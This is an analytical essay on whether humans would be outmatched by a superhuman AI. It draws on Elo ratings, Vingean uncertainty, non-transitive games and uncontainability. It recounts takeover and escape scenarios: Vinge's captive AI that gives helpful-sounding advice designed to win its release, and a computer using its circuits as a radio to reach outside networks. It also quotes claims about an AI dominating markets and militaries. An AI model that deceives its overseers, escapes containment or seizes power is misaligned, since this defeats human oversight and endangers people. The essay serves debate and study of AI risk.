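# Whether humans could be outmatched by a far more capable AI in domains they do not understand

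## What is the claim, and what would count as being outmatched?

Researchers who study AI risk have long argued that people would lose any serious conflict with a far more capable AI, even though nobody can say in advance how. Similarly, a chess spectator can predict that a grandmaster will beat a beginner without being able to predict the moves. The dispute is over how far this reasoning applies outside games, where a conflict could involve laboratory discoveries, propaganda and war.

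Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave the best-known version of the claim in TIME in March 2023. He wrote that humanity would likely suffer a "total loss" against a superhuman intelligence that opposed it. He compared this to a ten-year-old playing chess against Stockfish 15 (a program far stronger than any human player), the 11th century fighting the 21st, and Australopithecus (a small-brained early relative of humans) fighting Homo sapiens.

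These three contests are quite different. The child and the program start with equal pieces and obey the same rules, so only skill separates them. People of the 11th century had the same brains as people today but would lose because the 21st century has more knowledge, more industry and many times the population. Only the Australopithecus comparison sets a less capable kind of mind against a more capable one in the open world. At the start of a conflict, an AI might have Stockfish's skill but none of the 21st century's factories. Yudkowsky saw this difficulty and answered that laboratories already produce proteins from DNA sequences that customers email them, so an AI on the internet could begin building artificial life forms that way. The three comparisons lend little support to that claim, which is about biology and chemistry.

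### Origins

The worry goes back at least to 1951. The mathematician Alan Turing thought that machines would soon outstrip human powers and that "we should have to expect the machines to take control" (quoted in Muehlhauser, 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*).

The statistician I. J. Good gave a reason to expect a wide gap. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, which could do the same in turn. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He was hopeful about it, and wrote in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He also thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century. Nobody did, but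 his claim about what such a machine could do does not depend on when it is built.

Good had attached the proviso that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The mathematician and novelist Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, thought that Good had passed over the most disturbing consequence. Such a machine, he wrote, would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees. Vinge asked his readers to imagine being captives who think a million times faster than their masters. In one week of the masters' time, a captive would have about 19,000 years to think, and Vinge had little doubt that the captive could devise helpful-sounding advice that would incidentally lead to release. He considered such greater speed only "weak" superhumanity. A dog's mind running at high speed for a thousand years might never reach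 a human insight, so "strong" superhumanity would have to differ in more than speed.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compared humans facing a superintelligence to gorillas, whose fate now depends more on humans than on the gorillas themselves. He used the term for an AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all kinds of thinking. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group summary of the relevant chapter, describes the three forms he distinguished. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only faster; Bostrom put the components of digital hardware at ten million times the speed of neurons. A collective superintelligence gains its power from the number and organisation of smaller minds, and does best on work that can be divided into parallel parts. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot do at all. Bostrom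 thought that any of the three could eventually build the other two, so all three could eventually achieve the same things despite their different initial abilities.

People, however, already have the advantage of numbers. Eight billion humans with universities, armies and markets form a kind of collective intelligence, and an AI would have to beat that collective, which is much harder than beating its cleverest member. But according to the reading-group notes, companies and governments tend to respond more slowly than the people in them unless somebody has thought the problem through beforehand.

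### Domains, and being outmatched in them

A domain is a field of action with its own possible moves and rules, such as chemistry. In a closed domain, such as chess on the board, the rules fix every possible move in advance and the players know them all. A rich domain has too many possible moves to list, and some of them are unknown. *Advanced agent properties*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI safety, gives human psychology as an example. Arbital uses a slightly different test of richness, which is whether more computing power keeps finding better solutions. Tic-tac-toe fails that test because a computer can explore the whole game. Chess would pass, although it has no unknown moves.

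The same entry notes that tic-tac-toe stops being simple when the problem is to beat a human opponent, because one might distract or bribe them. The same is true of any game. Chess is a closed domain only as long as an arbiter limits the players to moves on the board, and a conflict between people and an AI would have no arbiter.

A side is outmatched when its opponent has a high probability of getting the outcome it wants against the best play the weaker side can produce. A child playing Stockfish is outmatched because, although a perfect player would find strong replies to the program's moves, the child will not. The test therefore counts only the play that the weaker side can find with all its tools, allies and preparation. Whether a side is outmatched also depends on what the stronger side wants, since avoiding defeat is easier than winning outright.

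### How far a gap in skill predicts the result

Chess players have a measure of how much a given margin is worth. An Elo rating, named after the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo, is a number fitted to game results, such that the difference between two players' numbers predicts their average score against each other. For the weaker player the formula is:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(gap/400))

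The gap is the stronger player's rating minus the weaker player's. Each additional 400 points multiplies the ratio of the stronger player's expected score to the weaker player's by ten.

| Rating gap | 10^(gap/400) | Weaker player's expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 3.16 | 1/4.16, about 24% |
| 400 | 10 | 1/11, about 9% |
| 800 | 100 | 1/101, about 1% |

Expected score counts a draw as half a point, so it can differ from the chance of winning. A score of 9 percent over a hundred games could come from 9 wins and 91 losses, or from 18 draws and 82 losses. If the stronger side has to win to get what it wants, each of those draws is a successful defence by the weaker side.

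The number of contests also matters. If a player with an 800-point advantage plays a hundred independent games with no draws, that player has about a 99 percent chance of winning any single game but only about a 37 percent chance of winning all hundred. So an AI that could not survive a single defeat needs a much wider margin than an AI that needs only a single victory. Yudkowsky assumes that a single victory would be enough. He wrote in TIME that humanity would get no chance to learn from a first failure, because nobody would be left.

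The formula is unreliable at very large gaps. A player expected to score one point in a hundred games provides very little data for estimating the gap, and a player who loses every game provides none. In its rating regulations, the International Chess Federation, FIDE (2023), calls the rating difference at a score of zero "necessarily indeterminate" and shows it notionally as 800 points. FIDE also long counted any gap above 400 points as 400 when it updated ratings, but in October 2025 it dropped that rule for players rated 2650 and above, about 70 grandmasters. Friedel (2025) explains in *Why FIDE dropped the 400 point rule* that the change makes it harder for top players to collect points from much weaker opponents. Weaker players also win somewhat more often than Elo's original model predicts.

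Ratings also compare players only within one pool of opponents. Magnus Carlsen's highest rating is 2882, and one published figure for Stockfish 17 is 3640. The 758-point gap would give Carlsen an expected score of a little over 1 percent, but programs earn their ratings largely against other programs, so the two ratings are on different scales. For conflicts between humanity and an AI, there are no past results from which to calculate a rating for either side.

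### The argument in five steps

1. An AI could exceed humans by a wide margin in domains that matter.
2. Margins of that size decide contests reliably.
3. The real world offers moves that the weaker side cannot recognise.
4. Human numbers, resources and incumbency do not make up the difference.
5. So humans would lose if their interests and the AI's conflicted.

Much depends on what "exceed" means in the opening premise. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), which restates Bostrom's case as a series of propositions, objects that Bostrom never defines intelligence in a quantifiable way. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* likewise argues that the book's biggest weakness is its treatment of what intelligence is. This is a good objection, because if a capable AI simply means an AI that wins conflicts, the conclusion is true by definition. The argument has content only if one can measure capability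 separately, for instance by performance in science, forecasting or persuasion, and then ask whether that performance predicts who wins. Elo ratings meet a modest version of this requirement, since they use past games to predict future ones, but they do not predict what a chess champion would achieve in a war.

Unlike the other premises, the premise about unrecognisable moves answers the objection that humans would see an attack coming and block it. It isn't needed to show that the weaker side can lose, since a child who understands every legal chess move still loses to Stockfish. Arbital's entry describes solutions that people might not recognise as solutions even if told about them in advance, as someone from the 11th century might not understand a blueprint for an air conditioner. Evidence for this premise has to come from rich domains rather than from chess, and the two kinds of evidence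 are easy to confuse.

Incumbency, in the fourth premise, means that people already run the power stations, the courts and the armies. A material advantage does not always save the weaker player in chess, where masters can beat novices after giving up a queen. Arbital goes much further, suggesting that a sufficiently powerful AI might take over the stock market in a month with an initial $1,000, or defeat the world's combined militaries given a protein synthesizer and a 72-hour head start. The entry offers these as illustrations, without calculations.

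Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, considered a team with a billion-dollar budget in the discussion under KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014). If the team became a thousand times more productive, he wrote, it would still be smaller than the world's militaries, and at ten thousand times it would have a modest fraction of world output. He thought others were significantly more likely to seize a dominant AI firm's assets by force than the firm was to get away with stealing the world's resources. Yet he agreed with Bostrom that a very fast rise in capability could produce a decisive lead, especially if it took most of the world by surprise. On Christiano's account, the fourth premise depends largely on how quickly the gap opens and how much warning people have.

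### Decisive strategic advantage

Bostrom calls the winning position a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead in technology and other resources large enough for its holder to dominate the world completely. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) proposes a stricter definition, under which the holder must have effective countermeasures against all possible moves by the opponents. Outmatching an opponent requires less than this. A grandmaster outmatches a beginner without having prepared for every possible line of play, because the beginner will not find the lines that would cause trouble.

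Domination also requires more than destruction does. *Decisive strategic advantage*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that a dominant power may have to withstand future attacks as well as present ones, and that technology sufficient to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be sufficient today. An AI that destroyed humanity and perished with it would never have held a decisive strategic advantage, but it would still have outmatched humans if destruction was its goal.

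Superintelligence does not settle the matter by itself either. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022) argues that there may be no fixed level of ability at which an AI becomes dominant, and that a small lead is usually not enough. This weakens the claim that whichever AI comes first must rule, but it does less to weaken the five-step argument, which assumes a wide margin between the AI and people and does not depend on rival AIs falling behind.

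More recent writers often apply the term to governments. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) suggests that a nation that alone had superintelligence might overwhelm others as the conquistadors overwhelmed the Aztecs, and *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes how such a nation could forcibly stop all other AI programs. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) casts doubt on the plan because advanced AI systems will probably have goals of their own. Its open research questions include what level of intelligence the advantage would require and whether persuasion and propaganda could achieve it without physical or cyber attacks.

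### What the argument leaves open

The five steps don't show that an AI's interests would conflict with those of humans. Their conclusion is conditional on such a conflict, as was Yudkowsky's sentence in TIME, which concerned an *opposed* superhuman intelligence. He also claims that an AI built under present conditions would not care about people, but for separate reasons to do with how developers train such systems. *Don't Fear the Reaper* likewise separates Bostrom's proposition that sufficient intelligence brings a decisive strategic advantage from the proposition that a machine's goals would probably be at odds with humanity's. A reader can accept either without the other. Good, for example, expected an enormous gap in ability but still thought that human survival depended on building the machine.

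## How can one expect to lose without knowing the winning moves?

A beginner who could predict every move of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could play chess as well as Deep Blue by making the same moves. Beginners play far worse than that, so they cannot predict all the moves. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* states more generally that less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones in domains too complicated for perfect play. The principle is named after Vinge, who once tried to write a story about a mind much greater than his own. The editor John Campbell rejected it and told him that nobody else could write it either.

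The principle applies to whole games, since a novice can often predict a single move, such as an obvious recapture, that good and bad players alike would make. The entry adds the condition "without machine aid" because anyone with a copy of a program can predict its moves by running it. A commenter there points out that a person could work through Deep Blue's calculations on paper, and wonders whether the program is better at chess or only faster. But the calculation would take far too long, as the commenter admits, and a prediction that arrives after the move is useless in a conflict.

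Vingean uncertainty means being unsure what a more capable agent will do but fairly sure that it will reach its goal. That confidence about the outcome is the reason to expect defeat. Vinge's principle alone is not enough, since a toddler's moves are hard to predict too.

### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

An imaginary player called RandomBlue shows how someone can know a lot about the result of a game while knowing little about the moves.

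Suppose a spectator writes down a probability for every legal move before each of Deep Blue's turns. Someone who knows the rules but has no skill at chess can still make calibrated forecasts, meaning that the probabilities match how often the moves are played. If there are 20 legal moves, the spectator can give each one 5 percent, and over many such positions the moves given 5 percent will be played 5 percent of the time.

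RandomBlue chooses each move by drawing at random from the probabilities the spectator assigns to Deep Blue's next move. The spectator's forecast of the next move is therefore the same for both players. Yet the spectator should expect Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose.

Take a position in which one of the 20 moves wins and the other 19 lose, and the spectator cannot tell which is which.

| Player | Spectator's forecast for each move | Chance of playing the winning move |
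|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue | 5% | close to 100% |
| RandomBlue | 5% | 5% |

RandomBlue's chances shrink quickly even if the choices are much easier. If half the moves preserve the win at each of ten critical turns, RandomBlue preserves it through all ten with probability (1/2)^10, or about one in a thousand.

The spectator knows that Deep Blue will play the winning move but not which move that is. Someone who could work out the consequences of all 20 moves would put nearly 100 percent on the winning one. RandomBlue would then draw that move too, and the two players would no longer differ. The same holds for a whole game. Multiplying the move forecasts along each possible game gives that game's probability, and adding up the probabilities of the games that end in victory gives the chance of winning. A forecaster who could do all this arithmetic would have to expect the same results from two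 players with identical move forecasts. Because both sides see the whole chessboard, the spectator has all the information about the position and lacks only the ability to calculate what follows from it.

RandomBlue's strength therefore depends on who makes the forecasts. A grandmaster's forecasts would give most of the weight to good moves, and a RandomBlue built from them would beat most people.

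Many simple processes also have unpredictable steps and a predictable result. In *Seq Rerun Belief in Intelligence*, a discussion of an essay by Yudkowsky, a commenter objects that nobody can predict a fair coin's individual tosses, although heads will come up about half the time in the long run. The coin is not intelligent, but it differs from Deep Blue. Replacing the tosses with random draws from our forecast of them would give the same result, while replacing Deep Blue's moves with random draws from our forecast of its moves would not.

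A commenter on the essay *Belief in Intelligence* raised the harder case of a thermostat. Someone who doesn't know the weather can't predict when the heating will come on, but can predict that the room will stay at 20°C. If the heater switched on at random with the same probabilities, the temperature would drift. So the comparison with RandomBlue identifies processes that steer towards a target, including very simple ones, but doesn't measure how intelligent they are.

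### What a surprising move should make one believe

If Deep Blue plays a move that the spectator thought very unlikely, its search has rated that move above all the others, so the spectator has probably overlooked something and should become more confident that Deep Blue will win. If RandomBlue plays the same move, it has probably picked a bad move at random, and the spectator should expect it to lose sooner.

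How likely an apparent blunder is to be a real one depends heavily on the player's record, as some invented numbers show. Suppose a master blunders once in 500 moves, but once in 25 moves plays a sound move that a particular spectator would mistake for a blunder. When that spectator sees the master apparently blunder, the odds are 20 to 1 that the move is sound. For a beginner who blunders once in 5 moves and finds a brilliant sacrifice once in 500, the odds are 100 to 1 that the move is a blunder.

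Professional Go players thought that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, was making mistakes, Yudkowsky wrote in comments published by the Future of Life Institute. They expected a strong player to build up visible territory early, but AlphaGo's objective was only to win, and the best way to win turned out to look different. He concluded that if a watcher thinks X is the best move and AlphaGo plays Y, either X is worse than the watcher thinks or Y is better.

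Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* calls an agent efficient relative to an observer, within a domain, if it never makes a real error that the observer can systematically predict. The observer therefore cannot tell in advance whether the agent's estimates will be too high or too low. Even a superintelligence might not know how many hydrogen atoms a star contains, but people should not expect to know that its estimate will be 10 percent too high. Similarly, the agent's strategy always serves its own preferences at least as well as the best alternative the observer can think of.

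The prices of heavily traded shares are the nearest existing example of efficient estimates. They can be badly wrong, but people who think they can reliably predict 10 percent changes in the share prices of large American companies over a month are mistaken. For actions, Arbital's example is a modern chess program, which is efficient relative to an ordinary player but may not be relative to a grandmaster, who might find a better move given hours to think.

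The argument about losing does not need an assumption as strong as efficiency. A reply in the discussion under the entry concedes that efficiency is "often overpowered as an assumption for the conclusion being offered". A chess program can make an occasional mistake that a grandmaster would spot and still beat that grandmaster in nearly every game. Similarly, companies are not efficient relative to outsiders, since their share prices often rise when they dismiss a chief executive whose mistakes those outsiders had noticed for years, but they can still defeat most individuals in a market or a lawsuit.

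Efficiency also does not guarantee victory. It is a comparison between what an agent does and what the observer would advise, given the agent's options. An efficient chess player with only a king left will still lose to a novice who has a king and queen and knows how to give checkmate.

### What the inference needs

In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky imagines a friend driving him to the airport in a city he does not know. He can predict that they will arrive without being able to predict any of the turns. To do so, he must believe that his friend wants him to catch the flight, plans well enough to get there and knows the streets. In general, predicting an outcome without knowing the steps requires a known goal and evidence that the agent gets superior results, either in the same domain or in a closely related one.

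Evidence of skill can mislead if the goal is unknown. A grandmaster playing a child may decide to let the child win, and a spectator who knows only the grandmaster's record will confidently predict the wrong result. In a conflict between people and an AI, part of the AI's goal is known, because the conflict assumes that the AI wants something people are trying to prevent. If the AI is capable enough, one can predict that people will fail to prevent it, but not what else the AI would do or how much of what people value would survive.

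Unpredictability means very little without evidence of superior results. A stranger who plays a bizarre chess opening could be a genius or a beginner. Good results also support confidence only in the domain where they occurred and in similar ones. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* gives the example of a novice facing a strong chess program. The novice cannot imagine everything the program might do on the board, but knows that it will not reach out and knock the board over.

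Kasparov's chess record is good evidence of how he would do from a different starting position, but poor evidence of how he would do in a boxing match. All the evidence about how a conflict between humanity and an AI would go comes from other domains, so the confidence it justifies depends on how similar those domains are to such a conflict.

### Is the argument circular?

The online essay *AI as the slightly unbeatable opponent* defines intelligence as whatever allows an agent to choose what happens despite active opposition. An AI more intelligent than all humans would therefore decide what happens, and the essay concludes that "there are no extra argument steps necessary". This follows from the definition, but it doesn't help identify which machines to worry about. If people switched off a machine that had outperformed them in every test, that machine would not, by this definition, have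 been more intelligent than they were.

*Belief in Intelligence* argues that one can expect a player to win without being able to predict the player's moves. Yudkowsky compares Kasparov with an ordinary grandmaster. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell their styles apart, so he would make the same guess about either one's next move. But his belief that Kasparov is better predicts that Kasparov will win most games between them. A series of draws or losses for Kasparov would count against that belief.

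Predicting that Kasparov will win because he is the better player is not circular, since the evidence that he is better comes from his earlier games and not from the game being predicted. For an AI, the evidence would have to come from fields such as science, and success there may not predict success in a conflict.

The essay also offers some support that doesn't depend on its definition. In its example, a team game based on the video game Dota 2, each additional 1,500 rating points triples a player's odds of winning. Going from an average rating of 2,000 to the maximum of about 14,000 would multiply the odds by 3^8, to 6,561 to 1. That gap covers almost the whole scale, but the essay claims that an AI need only be *slightly* more consistent than people, and a gap of 1,500 points gives odds of only 3 to 1.

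A small advantage can become decisive if it applies many times. A side with a 55 percent chance of winning each of 1,000 independent rounds has about a 99.9 percent chance of winning most of them. This calculation assumes the rounds count equally and the weaker side cannot learn from its losses or stop playing.

### Is anyone simply better?

Another objection is that everyone is better at some things and worse at others, so perhaps nobody is more capable than anybody else overall.

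Yudkowsky answers this in a parable, *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect*. Mr. Humman, a club player in a small town, believes he belongs to a "top tier" of chess players who differ only in their particular strengths. When an International Master called Mr. Assi visits, Humman gives himself a 40 percent chance of beating him. Tessa, a young woman in the town, points out that under the Elo formula he would need a rating of 2330 to have that chance against a player rated 2400. Humman loses, even though Assi is playing two other opponents and editing an essay at the same time. Humman blames luck, then suggests that they play as a team to cover each other's weaknesses.

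Tessa answers that a rating works because results are mostly consistent, not because there is a single number inside anyone's head. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C. This did not have to be true of chess, but it is. She imagines an arrow for every position, pointing towards the player who would probably choose the better move there. If 90 percent of the arrows point towards one player, the other may have real strengths and still lose almost every game. Humman would be no use as a teammate either, because Assi could answer any question about the game in less time than it would take to explain the question to him.

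The conversation then turns to AI. Humman insists that humans already belong to the top tier of intelligence, and Tessa replies that his reasoning would also prove that humans are no smarter than squirrels. He then argues that nothing can be smarter than a mind able to simulate any process. She answers that by this standard a computer from 1945 would be as intelligent as a person, and that someone could simulate a language model on paper without understanding its reasoning. The story ends when robots the size of mosquitoes kill them both.

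The squirrel argument is a good reply to anyone who says that minds cannot be ranked at all. It doesn't establish how far above humans a mind could be, or that such a mind would win a conflict. Tessa mostly answers those questions by listing advantages an AI might have, such as thinking thousands of times faster or sharing memories between copies. The robots don't prove anything about either question.

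Many readers, including some who agreed with its conclusion, found the story too long and condescending, and complained that Humman was a caricature. One wrote that nobody with influence in current debates about AI reasons like him. Another disagreed, pointing to people at DeepMind who cite comparative advantage (the principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything) as a reason to expect AI to turn out well.

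A more serious criticism is that Tessa's arrows represent one move as better than another regardless of the opponent, but a move might work well against cautious players and badly against aggressive ones. Other commenters replied by citing Zermelo's theorem, which implies that every chess position is a win, a draw or a loss if both sides play perfectly. A move that turns a won position into a drawn one is therefore a mistake against any opponent. But this gives only three grades of position, and Tessa's arrows were supposed to have lengths as well.

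To show how much the three grades leave out, one commenter described two imaginary programs that never make such a mistake. Bot A chooses the safe moves that people are most likely to answer badly. Bot B offers a draw whenever the position is theoretically drawn and resigns whenever it is lost. If chess is a draw with perfect play, Bot A would beat people every time and Bot B would draw with them, even though both would play perfect moves.

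### When rankings are not transitive

Tessa's claim fails when A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A, as in rock-paper-scissors. Elo ratings cannot represent such a cycle, because A would need a higher rating than B, B a higher one than C, and C a higher one than A.

Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, proposed that cycles are common at middling levels of skill and become rare towards the best and worst play. If height represents skill and width represents the number of cycles, the game has the shape of a spinning top. They reported finding this shape in all nine real games they analysed.

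They also proved that very long cycles exist. The theorem depends on how much information each player can send through moves while a win and a loss are both still possible. If each player can send *n* bits, then for any table of results among 2^*n* strategies (rounded down), some set of strategies produces exactly those results. Roughly, the strategies can use their early moves to identify themselves and then win or lose as the table requires. Tic-tac-toe allows 5.58 bits, which is enough for 47 strategies. Go allows at least 1,000 bits, so it contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. But these strategies play badly and people are unlikely to use them, so the theorem gives a weak player no practical way to beat a strong one.

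Records of human games fit the proposed shape. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) used a billion chess games and found the most cycles at the ratings where most players are. *JiangJun* (2023) found a similar pattern in more than 10,000 games of xiangqi (Chinese chess). The xiangqi evidence is weaker than it looks, because where the records contained no suitable games, the researchers filled in the results that Elo ratings predict. Those predictions cannot contain cycles, so the method would find fewer cycles among very strong and very weak players if they had fewer recorded games. The pattern also varies between games. *Navigating the Landscape of Multiplayer Games* (2020) found a strong correlation between a strategy's strength and its number of cyclical relations among programs trained to play StarCraft II, but not in the board game Hex.

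In the simplest version of the model by Czarnecki and colleagues, strategies fall into layers. Every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one, and cycles occur only within a layer. Style can therefore decide a game only between players in the same layer. A commenter on the parable made the same point about Humman, saying that skill usually decides a game between two randomly chosen players and that style matters only when they are closely matched.

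However, a program can be far better than humans without being close to perfect. It could still be in the wide part of the spinning top, with weaknesses that a particular style of play can exploit. Czarnecki and colleagues mention that human players found exploits in OpenAI Five, a program that played Dota 2.

The model also describes only one game at a time. Even in chess, the best player at slow games may not be the best at fast ones, and a conflict between people and an AI could involve activities that differ much more. An AI that was better than people at persuasion but worse at manufacturing might win or lose depending on which decided the outcome. It could outmatch people without being better at everything, but it would have to be ahead in the activity that decided the conflict, or be able to shift the conflict to one where it was ahead.

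## What changes when the weaker side does not understand the domain?

A beaten chess player can usually work out what went wrong by replaying the game, because both players knew the rules and could see the board. A side that loses a conflict over propaganda or weapons research may never learn why it lost. How bad its position is depends on why it did not foresee the winning move.

### Three grades of not understanding

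In the mildest case, a person could not have found a move but can follow it once it is played. AlphaGo played such a move, the 37th, in the second game of its match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) describes it as an exceptionally strong new idea that surprised both Lee and the commentators. But Go players could study it afterwards.

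A strategy is unrecognisable to a person if they would not expect it to work even after seeing all of it beforehand, because it relies on facts they do not know. In Arbital's example, someone in the 11th century wants to cool a house. Running cold river water over the surfaces of a room would make sense to them, but a sketch of an air conditioner would not. An air conditioner heats a vapour by compressing it, releases the heat outdoors, and then lets the fluid expand and turn cold inside the house. Someone who does not know about electric motors or how pressure affects temperature has no reason to expect this design to cool a house better than any other metal box with pipes.

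An idea is ungraspable to someone if no amount of teaching would make them understand it. For example, a chimpanzee can enjoy the cool air from an air conditioner, but nobody can teach it how the machine works.

An hour's physics lesson might be enough for the medieval observer, but an opponent in a conflict has no reason to give one. While the conflict lasts, a strategy the weaker side could understand if taught can therefore be as dangerous as one it could never understand. Suppose defenders steal a hostile AI's plans. They can prepare if the plans contain only moves they hadn't thought of but can understand. But they may dismiss the plans as nonsense if those plans rely on facts they don't know.

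The weaker side can stop a strategy without understanding it. A medieval soldier who knew that an air conditioner mattered could wreck it with an axe. Ignorance is most harmful when the weaker side doesn't know what to attack, or notices the strategy only after it has worked.

### Strong uncontainability

Arbital calls an agent cognitively uncontainable when people cannot foresee the strategies it might use. A program that is less competent than people overall can still surprise them if it searches a part of a rich domain that they find hard to handle. Most anecdotes about surprising algorithms fit this description.

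Strong uncontainability also requires the agent to know facts that people do not, and to be able to use them to form strategies that people cannot recognise. Whether an agent meets this condition depends on the domain and on who is watching. No agent meets it at tic-tac-toe on paper, because anyone who knows the basic strategies can always draw.

One argument that a very capable AI would be strongly uncontainable is that people only partly understand some important domains, such as human psychology. Much of how human psychology works is unknown, and the ways of exploiting it that people have already found were often surprising, so there are probably more to find. But to find them, an AI would need experiments on people or good enough records of past behaviour. A plan that relied on an untested quirk of human behaviour could easily fail.

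The best modern solutions to most practical problems would have made no sense to people in the 10th century. If they thought they knew all the important laws of nature, they were wrong, and people today could be wrong in the same way. This history is good evidence that there are strategies people today would not recognise. It is weaker evidence that a more intelligent mind could find them quickly, since people needed a thousand years of trial, error and measurement to get from the 10th century to the air conditioner.

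The main counterargument is that people understand some domains very well. Even an arbitrarily intelligent agent should not be able to turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents. A lead atom has 82 protons and a gold atom has 79, and chemical reactions rearrange electrons without changing the number of protons. Chemists have measured these rules very precisely and know the physics that produces them.

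Knowing that something is impossible usually rules out one way of reaching a goal, not the goal itself. Chemistry cannot turn other elements into gold, but physicists can make tiny amounts with particle accelerators, and a person who wants gold can steal it or persuade its owner to hand it over. Defenders who know the limits of chemistry can ignore chemical methods, but they still need to guard against theft and persuasion.

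The Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why people see no sign of other civilisations in such a large and old universe, is weak evidence about the limits of any agent. If faster-than-light travel were possible, it would be even harder to explain why nobody has arrived. This counts against some spectacular surprises in physics, but not against a surprising way to make a protein or win an election, because nobody on another planet would notice those.

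### Is almost every real problem a rich domain?

Knowing the laws of one domain would be a better defence if conflicts stayed inside it. They may not, if almost every real problem is a rich domain, or at least might be. Most things affect many other things, so there are usually ways to reach a goal that are unrelated to the obvious one.

For example, a chess player in a real room could win by choosing moves that exploit the opponent's psychological weaknesses, by annoying the opponent, or by offering sweets or a promise to lose future games. The player could also drug or shoot the opponent, switch the pieces when nobody is looking, bribe the referees, or tamper with the cameras to make the opponent appear to have cheated. A computer might use badly designed circuits as a radio, connect to a nearby wireless network and get outside help. A player who only wanted the prize money could ignore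 the game and get money some other way.

Nearly everything on this list is easy to understand once someone mentions it, so the list does not show that any of these moves are unrecognisable. Only the arguments about unknown facts could support that claim.

"Almost every" is also vague. In a more precise version, people should assign at least a one-in-three chance of cognitive uncontainability to any superintelligence with more options than a machine that only reports whether mathematical statements have proofs. At that probability, people would be right to expect containment in many cases, but the risk would still be alarming if a single failure were final.

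Even if everything affects everything else, an effect is useful to an agent only if the agent can isolate and control it. A pebble thrown on Earth has a gravitational effect on the Moon, but nobody could steer the Moon by throwing pebbles. This is why some researchers hope to keep an AI safe by limiting it to very few outputs, such as answers about proofs. An AI that can send emails and hire people controls many more effects.

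### The argument of "We'd Lose"

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the case in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that losing control is the default outcome of building superhuman AI, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025). Chapter 6, "We'd Lose", is about what happens if people then have to fight it.

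The chapter covers how an AI could beat humanity and how it could threaten anyone while stuck inside a computer. It also responds to the objections that the argument assumes physically impossible technology and that an AI would take a long time to gain a decisive technological lead. The book's online *Resources for Chapter 6* add that trying to counter, contain or keep up with superintelligent AIs would be "a dicey affair".

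The reply to the objection about physics resembles the argument that one can predict a grandmaster's victory without predicting the moves. In *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, Yudkowsky and Soares concede that the exact technologies in the book's story are speculative, but they think it is easier to predict that a superintelligence's technology would run close to the physical limits. Researchers are already trying to build one of their examples, the neo-ribosome, an artificial version of the ribosomes that make proteins in cells. If the laws of physics allow much better technology than people have now, an AI would not have to break them.

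An objection to one technology therefore does little to weaken the argument. If neo-ribosomes were impractical, Yudkowsky and Soares could say that a superintelligence would use something else. But a prediction that doesn't depend on any of its examples needs other support, and much of that comes from past technological surprises.

A Lawfare article describes how the book uses such surprises to argue that superintelligence itself is possible. Airplanes, nuclear weapons and rockets once seemed unattainable, but physics permitted them, and nothing in physics requires silicon minds to remain inferior to biological ones. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks superintelligence is physically impossible. But the list is a one-sided guide to what an AI could build, because it includes only successes and leaves out things that seemed unattainable and were, such as perpetual motion machines.

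We can also infer little about speed from the fact that something is physically possible. Physicists worked out in the 1930s how fusion powers the Sun, but nobody has yet built a fusion power station that supplies a city. The objection about time is therefore more serious. People would have many chances to respond if an AI needed fifty years of visible experiments to approach the physical limits, but they might have none if it needed only a month.

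### Chess endgames that nobody can explain

In chess, the weaker side can know every rule and still not understand the play. An endgame database lists every possible position with a particular set of pieces, along with the result of perfect play from each. To build one, a programmer starts from the checkmate positions and works backwards, finding the positions where White can give mate, then those where Black cannot prevent White from doing so on the next move, and so on until there are no more winning positions to find.

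In 1991, Lewis Stiller used this method on endgames with six pieces. Experts had thought that a rook and bishop, or a rook and knight, could usually only draw against two knights. Stiller found that the side with the rook wins about 95 percent of the positions. In the longest wins, more than 200 moves pass before the first capture, and experts who play through them cannot explain what most of the moves are for. ChessBase's *8 piece endgame tablebases first findings and interview* reports a forced mate in 549 moves with seven pieces, found in 2012, and a 584-move solution with eight.

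Databases also corrected a much older belief among chess players. The endgame magazine EG reported that Belle, a chess machine built by Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories, had shown that two bishops almost always beat a single knight. The win can take 66 moves without a capture. The bishops win even against a defensive position named after the 19th-century analysts Kling and Horwitz, which players had treated as unbreakable.

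In the 1970s, the American grandmaster Walter Browne played Belle with a king and queen against the program's king and rook, an endgame that the side with the queen can win in theory. The rules allow a draw if 50 moves pass without a capture or a pawn move. According to *Browne v Belle*, notes by DavidMMIX, the first game stopped after 45 moves because Browne accepted that he could not win in time. Rubery writes in *Mark Rubery Chess* that Browne prepared better for a rematch and captured the rook on move 50, the last move allowed. Rubery dates the first game to 1978, but *(Game-)tree searcher search*, an article in the ICGA Journal, dates Thompson's demonstration to 1977.

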